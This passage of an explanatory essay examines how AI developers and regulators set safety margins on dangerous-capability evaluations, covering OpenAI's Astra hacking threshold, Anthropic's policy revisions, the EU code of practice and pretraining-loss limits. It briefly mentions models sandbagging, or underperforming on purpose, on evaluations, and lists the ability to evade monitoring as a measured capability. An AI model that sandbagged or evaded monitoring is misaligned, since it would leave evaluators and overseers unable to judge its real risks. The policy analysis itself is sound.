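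The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accepted that evaluations give lower bounds but objected that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". It proposed adding a safety buffer based on a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would achieve. Anthropic abandoned its own buffer because nobody knows the right size, but that uncertainty is a reason to use a wide buffer or publish a range. A developer that states no buffer size still assumes one whenever it decides that a score is low enough, and outsiders can't check it.

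If OpenAI suspects that a model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, it may use a method that overcomes this or "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would otherwise have scored. OpenAI could treat ordinary under-elicitation the same way.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its framework by August 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had taken the early evidence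 seriously and kept testing, which is how a margin should work, because a developer that waited for conclusive proof would have had no warning period.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set a stricter burden of proof. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", or else act as though the model had crossed it. A model's failure on a test was therefore not enough to show that it was below the threshold. The rule covered only "widely accessible" enhancements, so a state's private methods would not count.

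The 2026 policy replaces most of the fixed tests with what Anthropic calls a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it if competitors do not. It commits instead to publishing its reasoning, which makes outside review more important. For the February 2026 Risk Report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. These would help it examine an argument in a way that a test score could not.

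One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the difference matters because the policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold.

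thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic had been right to release that model under its existing protections, but that the company's process for such decisions was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for the next one. An argument gives a developer more freedom than a fixed test does. It can use the freedom to consider evidence that a test would ignore, or to explain away a result it doesn't like, and readers of a redacted report may be unable to tell which it has done.

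In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any leading model's reinforcement learning continues. The company treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as a goal to work towards, and is working on a framework to codify the practice.

### The European code and other laws

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) applies to the most advanced models. Appendix 3 calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what the relevant misuse actors could do, which turns the second assumption of the inability argument into a requirement. Meeting it is fairly easy when the actor is a lone amateur but harder when the actor is a state, because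 the developer may not know what a state could do.

The phrase "state of the art" is useful here because what it requires changes over time, so a developer that kept using a good scaffold from 2025 would fall behind the standard. According to the chapter, assessments should also include the software a model may be built into and the computing resources available while it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. A test with a small token budget would therefore be hard to defend if users could obviously use many more tokens.

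The chapter combines most of the methods described above. Developers must choose trigger points for lighter tests, based for example on time, training computation or the computation available at inference. These tests need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, but a full assessment is due at least before a model goes on the market. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range, and they must state its assumptions and uncertainties. An August 2025 safety and security framework on METR's website (METR, 2025) adds that evaluations should include "appropriate safety margins", which leaves the size of the margins to the developer.

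Practice falls short of these terms. METR had half the time with Claude Opus 5.5 that the code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The framework that received half marks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lacked the comparison with threat actors that Appendix 3 calls for.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, built on the companies' voluntary frameworks, as did the EU's AI Act. If a law draws on a company's framework, vague wording about margins can easily carry over into the company's legal obligations. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for further legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would be a margin of time that evaluators could use for longer tests.

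### A limit that needs no elicitation

Because elicitation is so uncertain, it would be useful to base limits on a measurement that doesn't require it. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Measuring it takes no scaffold, tools or clever prompts. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not go past each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

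Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, show how much that can matter:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
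|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but is less capable than o1 or o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan also warned that developers could change their measured loss by adjusting their training or the format of the test, and that a limit might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

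Loss therefore avoids one kind of under-elicitation by leaving out most of what elicitation and later training add. It could still help by signalling when to test. Anthropic favours combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first two are again open to under-elicitation.

### What a margin costs

A wider safety margin misses fewer dangerous models but flags more harmless ones. If the invented projection of 48% has a standard error of 8 points, the chance that the true figure exceeds the 50% threshold is about 40%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the projection would have to be below about 37%, and to reduce it to 1%, below about 31%. Since 28 points of the projection come from the allowances for tokens and scaffolds, the model would have to score below about 9% or 3% on the actual test, and almost any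 model that could do the tasks at all would score higher.

Whether that is too cautious depends on the two kinds of error. If a false alarm costs F and a missed danger costs M, it makes sense to treat a model as dangerous when the probability that it is exceeds

F / (F + M).

If missing a dangerous model would be 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the cut-off is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. The ratio could be far higher for a possible pandemic, but it might be lower for ordinary computer crime, especially if the same model helps defenders find flaws in their own systems.

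False alarms have drawbacks. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. A developer that delays a model may also fall behind a less careful competitor, which Anthropic gave as the main reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. It argued that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

A wide safety margin is easiest to maintain when crossing an early threshold has mild consequences. METR's protocol recommends that crossing one should often lead to a delay and better tests, rather than expensive protections against a risk that may not exist. A model that fails the first test can still pass a second, more thorough one. METR recognised that a developer under pressure might design the second test to get the answer it wants, so it wanted independent experts, and where possible the public, to examine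 any new test.

Laws that use training compute to decide which models to cover can also set the threshold too low, covering too many models, or too high, covering too few. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The chairs who drafted the European code had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, and they warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold. For California's SB 53, Anthropic originally supported a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations. But most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than that to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had also left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since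 June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵, accepting that this will probably cover more of its own models than of most competitors'.
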